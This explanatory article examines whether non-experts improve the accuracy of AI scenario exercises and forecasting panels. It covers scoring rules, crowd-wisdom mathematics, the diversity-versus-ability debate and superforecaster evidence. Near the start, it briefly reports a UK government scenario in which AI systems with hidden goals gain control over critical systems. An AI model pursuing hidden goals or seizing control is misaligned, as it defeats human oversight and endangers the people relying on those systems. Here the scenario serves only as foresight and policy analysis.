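# Does adding non-experts to AI scenario exercises make their forecasts more or less accurate?

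## What is an AI scenario exercise, and what would make one accurate?

An AI scenario exercise is an organised attempt to work out how the future of artificial intelligence might unfold by writing, discussing or acting out possible courses of events. Governments use these exercises to try out policies before they need them, and AI companies and research groups use them to look for dangers early. AI researchers know the technology, but the course of AI also depends on elections, wars, job markets, hospitals and schools, where they have no special expertise. Organisers therefore often bring in outsiders, such as skilled forecasters, economists, nurses and members of the public. Whether the outsiders make the result more accurate depends on what the exercise produces and which outsiders take part.

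### The main forms

A written scenario is a story, or a set of contrasting stories, about the years ahead. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and disruption stays modest, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems. The method behind them is fairly mechanical. For the first edition, in 2023, staff picked five questions that seemed both important and hard to answer, such as how capable AI will become and how far nations will cooperate. They gave each question two extreme answers, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and removed the inconsistent ones. A group of experts then voted for the final five from the remaining 13. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used a similar method for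 *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, reduced these to about ten storylines and wrote them out year by year.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead told one story in great detail, with two alternative endings. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they invited readers to check their predictions later.

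In a role-play exercise, people play presidents, ministers and company heads, and decide turn by turn what those characters would do. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game that had been run more than 30 times, with 3 to 70 players. A session usually had four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. Players negotiated, announced some actions and kept others secret, and a facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes using a random number generator. A later version with eight fixed roles grew into the game Intelligence Rising. The two-hour crisis exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran at the research organisation RAND, described in *Infinite Potential* (2025), follow the same idea.

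Unlike a scenario exercise, a forecasting panel doesn't use a story. Its members answer questions with numbers and dates, and the organisers aggregate (combine) the answers, for example by taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute runs such a panel on AI, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects) and 1,400 members of the public every month. Its fourth round, covered in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included questions on AI's role in AI research and on the valuations and hiring of technology companies.

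A Delphi study also collects judgements from a panel, but over several anonymous rounds. After each round, the panellists see the group's answers and may revise their own. Anonymity is meant to keep famous or outspoken panellists from having more influence than the others. CFG borrowed parts of this method. It sent drafts to 20 outside specialists, gathered written comments and revised the drafts over several months. It also invited the specialists to debate the drafts online, which would not happen in a strict Delphi study.

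Organisers mix these forms freely. About 25 role-plays, plus comments from more than 100 people, went into *AI 2027*.

### A list, a set of probabilities, a picture of behaviour

An exercise can produce a list of things that might happen, probabilities for those things, or a description of how governments and companies would act. It can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A list goes wrong by leaving something out, and the gap is hard to see at the time. The staff of the Government Office for Science acknowledge that their framework has no question devoted to AI's effects on society, and they suggest that policymakers who care about loneliness, inequality or the quality of jobs develop those points themselves. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine. The team dropped mass public backlash and a sharp rise in unemployment from the core set because they judged the backlash to be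 a cause of other factors on the list and the unemployment to be an effect of them. That reasoning is sound if the aim is a compact set of independent factors, but someone from outside the field might have argued against the cuts.

Probabilities go wrong by being too high or too low, which only a long run of questions can reveal.

A scenario's picture of behaviour is wrong when the real government or company does something else. *AI 2027* is an example. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a follow-up the same team published in August 2026, estimated that AI was progressing about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but judged that the mid-2026 chapter had fared worse. In that chapter, the Chinese state pulls the country's AI projects together and puts a heavy priority on acquiring computing power. As far as the team could tell, this had not happened. "We aren't China experts," they wrote. The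 team came fairly close on the technology but missed a government's choices. This is only one case, but it is a reason to score forecasts of technology and behaviour separately.

The effect of adding non-experts therefore depends on the output. Another participant can only make a list longer, unless the organisers cut something to make room. Another person's estimate may move a median towards the truth or away from it. When the output is behaviour, a newcomer needs to know how the institution in question makes decisions. A retired diplomat who doesn't know how a neural network learns may be the best person in the room to play a foreign minister.

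### Which non-experts?

The word "non-expert" covers at least four sorts of people, and studies often lump them together.

Superforecasters usually know little about the subject in advance, but they are practised at turning scattered evidence into a probability and have a record of doing it well. Experts from other fields know a great deal about a related subject, such as the economics of automation or how laboratories handle dangerous viruses. Affected people live or work where an AI system is in use, so they know its effects at first hand, as a warehouse worker knows the software that sets the pace of the shift. Lay participants are members of the public with neither a specialism nor a forecasting record. One person can belong to several of these groups. For example, someone invited as a lay participant may have worked in a warehouse for ten years.

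Studies also differ in whom they count as an expert. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* are computer scientists, economists and technologists, so an economist who has never trained a model counts as an expert there but would be an outsider on a panel of machine-learning researchers. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, defines experts even more broadly, as anyone with a professional background in the technology under study, "either technical or domain based". That seems to include a radiologist who uses an AI tool every day, whom another organiser would invite as one of the affected people. A finding that experts beat non-experts, or the reverse, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study defined the two groups.

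How much say the non-experts have also matters, because an organiser can invite many of them and still let them have little effect on the result. The same review grades participation by level. At the "collaborate" level, participants help create the scenario but have less authority than the researchers, while at the "own" level they jointly design everything and have authority over the outcome. In one project it discusses, tenants adapted a future the research team had proposed, then speculated about what it would mean in their own homes, but the researchers still ran the process.

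The usual argument for inviting people affected by AI is that they improve the list of developments an exercise considers. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), a study built on scenario writing, argues that a varied group can spot coming trends and help decide which matter most. Even if that is right, it doesn't show whether the same group would assign accurate probabilities to those trends.

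### Keeping score

The Brier score is a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 every time.

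The squaring makes confident mistakes expensive. It also makes honesty the best policy, which is less obvious. Take events that really do have an 80% chance. A forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 over many of them. One who says 100%, to look decisive, averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. One who says 60%, to look careful, averages 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20 as well. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

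(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. A forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads scores 0.25, while a mediocre forecaster of sunrises scores close to zero. A fair comparison of experts and non-experts has to give both groups the same questions.

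Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. About 70% of the things a calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. Calibration is desirable, but it doesn't measure how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose two of ten possible AI incidents occur. A forecaster who gives all ten a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Another gives 90% to the two that occur and 10% to the other eight, and has a better Brier score of 0.01. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since all of the 90% events happened and none of the 10% ones did, but their forecasts are more useful for planning because they separate the incidents that occur from those that don't.

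Both measures work poorly for rare disasters, which are much of what AI risk panels discuss. If one person gives a catastrophe a 5% chance, another gives it 1%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0025 and 0.0001. They may disagree greatly about policy, but their scores are so close that it would take hundreds of similar questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

A list of risks can be judged by its coverage, the share of the important risks that it includes. If 20 serious harms emerge over a decade and the panel had named 12 of them, its coverage was 60%. A Brier score doesn't account for the other eight, because the panel never gave them probabilities. Coverage is hard to measure, though, because the total is known only afterwards and people will disagree about which harms belong in it.

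There is no agreed way to score how accurately an exercise predicts behaviour. The natural test is to compare each decision participants make with what the real actors later did.

### Why most AI scenarios get no score

Most AI scenarios come with no probabilities to put into the formula. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as out of scope, and says the real future will contain elements of all of them, so no outcome could show any one of them to be false. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think through each possibility rather than rank them. This is a defensible choice for testing a policy, since a planner wants futures that differ from one another, including some improbable ones, but it makes the scenarios' accuracy impossible to measure.

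Other scenarios apply only if some condition is met. The British ones leave out anything the UK government might do about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from the same group as *AI 2027*, follows a world in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. It calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and only the effects that follow from the agreement are forecasts. If there is no agreement, those forecasts can't be checked. Ordinary forecasts can be conditional too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a government or company does slow development, the forecast no longer applies and can't be called wrong, though people can disagree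 about whether the slowdown was substantial. Conditions can also go unstated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the group's earlier forecasts had not made clear whether they allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and that some of the forecasters had been leaving slowdowns out.

A forecast that an event will happen in 2040 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A date that is far too late can thus be proved wrong within two years, but a date that is too early can't be proved wrong until it passes. Early tallies of errors in long-range AI forecasts will therefore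 include more dates that were too late than too early.

*AI 2027* can be graded mostly because it attached dates to numerical predictions. It predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading AI company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts overall progress on such measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. The grade therefore varies by nearly 20 points depending on the method the graders chose, and they were assessing their own scenario. The scenario can't be given a Brier score because it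 didn't attach probabilities to its events.

Short-range surveys come closest to a proper test of AI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* compares one survey's forecasts with the results. Respondents expected a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also guessed the leading companies' combined revenue at about half the actual figure. Benchmarks and revenues over a year or two are most of what anyone can score on AI so far, so evidence on who forecasts well has to come largely from tournaments and from other subjects. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, subject experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about catastrophic risks. Among other subjects, the main source is world politics, where forecasts can be scored every month.

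## How can adding less accurate people make a group more accurate?

When a panel averages its members' estimates, their mistakes partly cancel. If one person guesses too high and another too low, the average lands between them, closer to the truth than at least one of them. Someone less accurate than everyone already on the panel can therefore improve its answer if that person tends to be wrong in a different way. This effect, often called the wisdom of crowds, follows from a few lines of algebra that also show when it fails.

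### The error of an average

Suppose several people estimate a number. Call the truth *t*, person *i*'s answer *xᵢ* and the average of all the answers *m*. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the person to the group's average and the distance from that average to the truth:

*xᵢ* − *t* = (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*).

Squaring both sides gives

(*xᵢ* − *t*)² = (*xᵢ* − *m*)² + 2(*xᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *t*) + (*m* − *t*)².

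Now average this over everyone in the group. The middle term vanishes, because the answers above *m* and the answers below it balance exactly. Moving one term across leaves

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)².

The squared error of a group's average answer equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread (variance) of their answers. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) and noted that it holds for any kind of predictor. It also holds when some members count for more than others, provided the weights sum to one. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Since a Brier score is a squared error, the identity also covers probabilities, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no questions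 that a team of AI models answers together.

Suppose the truth is 10 and two experts say 8 and 9. Their average is 8.5, so the group's squared error is 1.5² = 2.25. If a third person says 15, the average moves to 10.67 and the squared error falls to 0.44. If the third person says 5 instead, the average drops to 7.33 and the squared error rises to 7.11. Both guesses are off by 5, which is much worse than either expert's guess.

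| Answers | Members' average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 8, 9, 15 | 10 | 9.56 | 0.44 |
| 8, 9, 5 | 10 | 2.89 | 7.11 |

With these two experts, any third answer between 8.5 and 17.5 makes the average more accurate. An answer of 17 helps a little even though it is off by 7. The average was already too low, so an answer of 8 makes it worse, despite being off by only 2, the same as the first expert's.

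Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls it a mathematical mistake to conclude that an organiser should make the spread as large as possible. Both terms on the right depend on the same answers, so changing one generally changes the other. In one of Romaniega's examples, the spread more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, while the group's squared error grows from 0.0025 to 0.1056. The newcomer who said 5 also increased both the spread and the error. Page makes a similar point in *The Diversity Bonus*, writing that choosing the three people who differ most makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

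*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes that the identity also holds for squared error only if the group takes the mean of its answers, and forecasting panels often take the median. A median limits how much an outlier can help or hurt. In the example above, the newcomer who says 15 moves the median to 9, for a squared error of 1, and the one who says 5 moves it to 8, for a squared error of 4. But the median's squared error can be higher than the members' average squared error, while the mean's never can. If three people give an event a 10%, 10% and 90% chance and it happens, the median's Brier score is 0.81, the members' average score is 0.54, and the mean, 37%, scores 0.40.

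Even for means, "no worse than the average member" is a weak guarantee, because an organiser considering non-experts wants to know whether the panel will do better with them than without them. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgements has a lower expected squared error than one member picked at random, where the odds of picking each person can favour the more skilled. Crowds easily meet this standard. The paper also reports that a weighted average almost always beats relying on the single best member, unless someone can identify that member with certainty.

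A crowd can beat its individual members and still be inaccurate, though. Simmons and colleagues (2011) had people predict sports results and varied the betting information they saw, which made their predictions more biased. Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed this experiment. The crowd beat its individual members in every version, but it was "not particularly accurate".

### How much worse can a newcomer be?

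Nobody knows the true answer when a panel meets, so an organiser can't choose the person who will say 15. But the organiser can ask how large a newcomer's errors usually are and how closely they follow the experts' errors.

Take one expert source and one newcomer, either of which could be a single person or a group's average. Assume both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let the expert's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) be 1 and the newcomer's be *r*, so that *r* = 2 means the newcomer is typically twice as far out. Let ρ be the correlation of their errors. It is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one source tends to be too high when the other is too low. The plain average of the two sources then has an expected squared error of

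(1 + *r*² + 2ρ*r*) / 4.

The expert alone has an expected squared error of 1, so equal averaging beats the expert when

*r*² + 2ρ*r* < 3.

A newcomer whose errors are unrelated to the expert's can help even with a typical error up to 1.73 times as large. The limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.11 at 0.8, so a newcomer who mostly repeats the expert's mistakes has to be nearly as accurate as the expert to help.

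Equal weights are a blunt way to combine unequal sources. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each one's past errors to set its weight, and found that the combination could have a lower average squared error than either set alone. For two unbiased sources, the best weight on the newcomer is

*w* = (1 − ρ*r*) / (1 + *r*² − 2ρ*r*),

with the rest going to the expert. Suppose the newcomer's typical error is twice the expert's and the errors are unrelated. Equal averaging gives an expected squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the expert's 1. The formula gives the newcomer a weight of one fifth, and the error falls to 0.8. The same person does harm at one weight and good at another.

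The newcomer's best weight is positive only if ρ is below 1/*r*. Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, which would mean subtracting part of the newcomer's estimate from the expert's. Few organisers would do that, so in practice the newcomer's weight should be zero. Krogh and Vedelsby reached the same conclusion about neural networks, some of which can be so inaccurate or so similar to the rest that the group is more accurate without them.

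| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Equal averaging helps if *r* is below | Best weighting uses the newcomer if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

The right-hand column is more generous, but an organiser can use it only with decent estimates of *r* and ρ. Those estimates come from people's track records on similar questions, and AI panels have few such records.

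### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging reduces only the errors on which people differ. Each forecaster's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal part. The personal parts tend to cancel as the group grows, but the shared part stays in the average in full because it shifts every answer by the same amount.

If *n* equally good forecasters each have a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *c*, the expected squared error of their average is

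*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*.

With a correlation of 0.5, one forecaster scores 1, the average of ten scores 0.55 and the average of a hundred scores 0.505. Adding more forecasters can't bring the score below 0.5. A bias they all share is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

AI researchers have made shared errors of this sort. In the survey Todd recalls, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem was far too late. Surveying another thousand researchers from the same field would probably have produced a similar date.

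A panel can't detect a shared error by looking at its own answers. Wide disagreement does show that some members are far from the truth. The panel's squared error can't be negative, so the identity implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread of their answers. But Krogh and Vedelsby point out that close agreement doesn't imply a small error. An organiser who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will therefore put the most trust in a panel whose members all make the same mistake.

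Non-experts can correct an error that experts share only if they don't share it themselves. This is far from guaranteed for AI, since many outsiders will have formed their views from experts' public statements or the same news coverage the experts read. Discussion can also make people's errors more alike. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), who found that people's predictions became more similar when they could see one another's, and that the crowd's performance could suffer. In Davis-Stober and colleagues' own model, the ideal crowd has negatively correlated errors, which are better than unrelated ones. They compare this to an investor hedging by buying an asset that does well when the others do badly.

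The best number of non-experts depends on the size of the panel. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, model a group with several types of forecaster. Members of one type are equally accurate, and their errors resemble one another's more than they resemble those of other types. In a small group, they find, the most accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the type whose members have the lowest covariance with one another should dominate. (Covariance is the correlation of two people's errors multiplied by both their typical errors.)

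A made-up example shows why. Suppose experts have a typical error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, so the covariance is 0.5. Newcomers have a typical error of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2, so their covariance is 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. Suppose also that experts' errors are unrelated to newcomers' errors. The best panel of three has two experts and one newcomer, with an expected squared error of 0.58, against 0.67 for three experts. The best panel of 100 has 48 experts and 52 newcomers, with an expected squared error of 0.25, against 0.505 for 100 experts. Each newcomer's personal error matters a great deal in the small panel, but in the large one personal errors mostly cancel and the experts' shared error is the bigger problem.

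Inviting 52 people who are each less accurate than the experts halves the error, but much of that gain depends on the assumption that the two types' errors are uncorrelated. If an expert's error and a newcomer's had a correlation of only 0.25, the lowest expected squared error that any mix could reach, however large the panel, would rise from 0.24 to 0.42. The lower limit for experts alone is 0.5.

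For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015) finds that accuracy and diversity trade off linearly, so offsetting a given loss of accuracy takes the same amount of extra diversity wherever the group starts. Diversity here means that people's errors differ, and an organiser still has to find such people. Differences in age, profession or nationality may or may not lead to different errors.

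### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim in a 2004 paper that a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Advocates of diverse hiring and of citizen participation have cited this claim widely. Hong and Page's evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem, both about searching for the best solution to a problem, not estimating a number.

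Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) re-ran the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. It has a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher points represent better answers. Each solver is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the list 3, 7, 11 checks the point three steps ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with seven steps and eleven, and repeats the list until none of its numbers leads to a higher point. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when no solver can find a higher point.

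The nine solvers with the best individual scores reached an average height of 92.53. Nine randomly chosen solvers reached 94.82, and the random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best solvers did worse as a group because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Thompson (2014), a mathematician, argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem Hong and Page offered in support did little more than restate its own assumptions. Hong and Page assume that no single solver always finds the best answer, and that some solver in the pool will move on from any answer that isn't the best. They mean these assumptions to guarantee that the whole pool, working together, always finds the best answer. If it does, it obviously beats any one member.

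The theorem looks like a result about random groups only because Hong and Page allow unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson explains this with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. A random group picked by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and the fifty best solvers are taken from the results, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best one. In the model, the random group wins because it includes every solver, while the fifty copies do no better than one because they all get stuck in the same places. A real employer can't hire fifty copies of the best applicant, and fifty able people would divide up the work anyway.

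Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as stated. In the counterexample, the solvers keep sending each other back and forth between two points of equal, middling height and never reach the top. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. Groups built to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

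Defenders of the result have answered some of these criticisms. Page replied in 2015 that the counterexample broke one of his conditions, and Grim and colleagues agree that a rule about ties repairs the theorem. They also reject the argument about randomness because some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, as Singer, one of the team, argued in *Diversity, not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Romaniega counters that the condition Page quoted doesn't appear in the book Page cited for it, and that the wording that does appear is open to Thompson's counterexample. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in the same framework, from arguably more realistic assumptions, in which ability beats diversity. Romaniega doesn't claim that this theorem describes real groups either, only that the choice of assumptions determines the answer.

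The repaired theorem is true but has very little bearing on real groups, so the simulation deserves more scrutiny. Grim and colleagues found a weakness in its random landscapes. The solvers that do best on one have no advantage on the next, so the team suggests calling them the luckiest rather than the best. Real experts, however, can answer new questions in their field. When the researchers smoothed the landscapes, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, success on one began to carry over to others, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. The winner also depended on how the group worked together and on how many methods were available.

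The simulation is also of limited use for forecasting because every solver can see at once whether a new point is higher than the old one, so the group can discard bad suggestions and needs only one good one. A panel listing AI risks is in a roughly similar position, since its members can often recognise someone else's good idea. But a panel estimating the probability of a disaster cannot tell which member is closest, and everyone's errors go into the average. Page also requires more of the participants than popular accounts suggest. In slides for a talk, Page (2021) lists as a condition that the problem solvers "must all be smart".

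Research on real groups may suggest the opposite about which tasks favour diversity. According to the review of earlier work in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, diversity matters more than individual ability when a group has to estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more when the problem is technical and hard to solve.

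## Do skilled generalists forecast better than subject experts?

Some people without special knowledge of a subject forecast it about as well as experts do, and the best of them may do slightly better. The evidence for this is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Most of it concerns world politics, and much of it comes from the work of one psychologist, Philip Tetlock.

### Tetlock's political experts

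For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism to forecast events inside and outside their own fields. The project ran for almost 20 years. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it after the next election. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) puts it at 28,000. The first number is close to three times the second, so it probably counts the rating for each outcome separately.

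The experts Tetlock studied did little better than chance. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they were less accurate than simple rules that extend the recent past into the future, and much less accurate than more sophisticated statistical models. The economist John Kay reports that they also had little advantage over the people Tetlock called dilettantes, and that more famous experts made worse forecasts.

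The "dilettantes" in the study were experts answering questions outside their own area. The research consultancy Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found this definition in the book's last appendix. Kay likens the dilettantes to diligent newspaper readers, and many people misremember the study as showing that a well-read amateur can match a specialist. The closest thing to lay participants was a group of undergraduates who worked from a one-page summary of the issues, and they did far worse than either group of experts. Knowing a good deal about politics clearly helped, but specializing in the country in question added little.

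Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and people who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds when events surprise them foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. The best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Expertise had only a small average benefit because foxes forecast better in their own field than foxes from outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse in their own field than elsewhere.

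### How the superforecasters were found

Tetlock's study couldn't show whether some amateurs are unusually good, because nobody had yet looked for them. In 2011, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament that gave researchers the chance to look. Five university-based teams answered the same questions about world events, and each could recruit and combine forecasters as it liked. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that by the time the tournament ended in 2015, it had drawn more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions. IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, put the project's lead over the other four teams at 35 to 72%.

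The project's volunteers were not representative of the public. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of them, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over the first two years. Each had to have a degree and take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. Almost two thirds had postgraduate training, and 83% were men.

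The tournament used the original Brier score, which adds the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this is double the squared error for one answer, so scores run from 0 to 2 and answering 50% every time scores 0.5. Most questions closed within weeks or months, so a forecaster could build a long record in a single season.

After each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from the first year to the second, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), compared with the roughly 2% expected if the ranking had been pure luck. Across forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

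Those figures reflect the superforecasters' working conditions as well as their skill, though. They spent the second year in teams with other very good forecasters, while everyone else didn't, and in the project's experiments, teamwork and training improved accuracy. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". An organiser who hires one to fill in a questionnaire alone may therefore get less accurate forecasts than the tournament did.

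### The 30% claim

In November 2013, *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The claim spread quickly. The Washington Times (2014) repeated it from a radio report, alongside the story of a pharmacist who forecast world events using Google, and Slate Star Codex said the forecasters beat "professional CIA analysts".

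The only study anyone has produced in support is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It compares two sources of forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The first was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts with security clearances traded contracts on a classified network. A contract that pays one point if an event happens and trades at 0.6 implies a 60% chance. The second was the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts were combined in several ways. The analysts' market had an average error score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

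That method took recent forecasts from a mix of ordinary participants and superforecasters, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of superforecasters alone. It gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and high test scores, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Goldstein's team chose it after the results were known, as the most accurate of about 20 methods, although several others came within 2%. The lead shrinks or disappears with other ways of combining the project's forecasts.

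| How the project's forecasts were combined | Accuracy against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Average | Notably worse |
| The project's own prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Best weighting method | 34.7% better |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because both groups traded in a market. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, argue this in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). Yagudin also co-leads a forecasting group, so they had no obvious motive to understate the amateurs' skill. Much of the 34.7% probably comes from the project's algorithm, though nobody knows how the analysts would have scored if they had answered a poll and the algorithm had weighted their answers.

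Arb also criticizes the tournament for averaging each question's daily scores over the days the question was open. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within 100 days. If it happens on day 10, each day's forecast makes up a tenth of the score, and if it never happens, each makes up a hundredth. A low forecast on day 1 therefore hurts the score far more when the event comes early, so forecasters do better by stating probabilities higher than they believe. The project rewarded its poll participants on this basis, while the traders in both markets faced a different rule. It is unclear how much this affected the result.

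Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no data compare superforecasters directly with the analysts' market, but they argue indirectly that superforecasters would perhaps have been more accurate. The winning algorithm beat the analysts by a third in one year. The following year, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the algorithm's on the same questions. The inference is plausible, but it combines results on different questions from different years, and the people making it sell superforecasts.

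They also point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the 30% figure may have come from somewhere else. In 2017, the project's own researchers cited Goldstein's paper for the claim that superforecasters had outperformed analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%, though the paper could not have shown this.

### Did the analysts' market represent expert opinion?

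Even a fair win over the market would not show that generalists forecast better than subject experts. In the discussion of Arb's review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out that intelligence analysts specialise while the tournament's questions ranged widely, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Participants picked their own questions, and the public record doesn't show whether they kept to what they knew or treated the market as a break from work and tried something new.

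The market was also thin. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its life, or about 44 each, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Prices in a market with few trades can stay wrong for a long time because nobody corrects them. The selection of traders, however, could have made the market more accurate. Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell* that the analysts who joined were a small, self-selected group who probably liked making numerical forecasts and may have been better at it than their colleagues.

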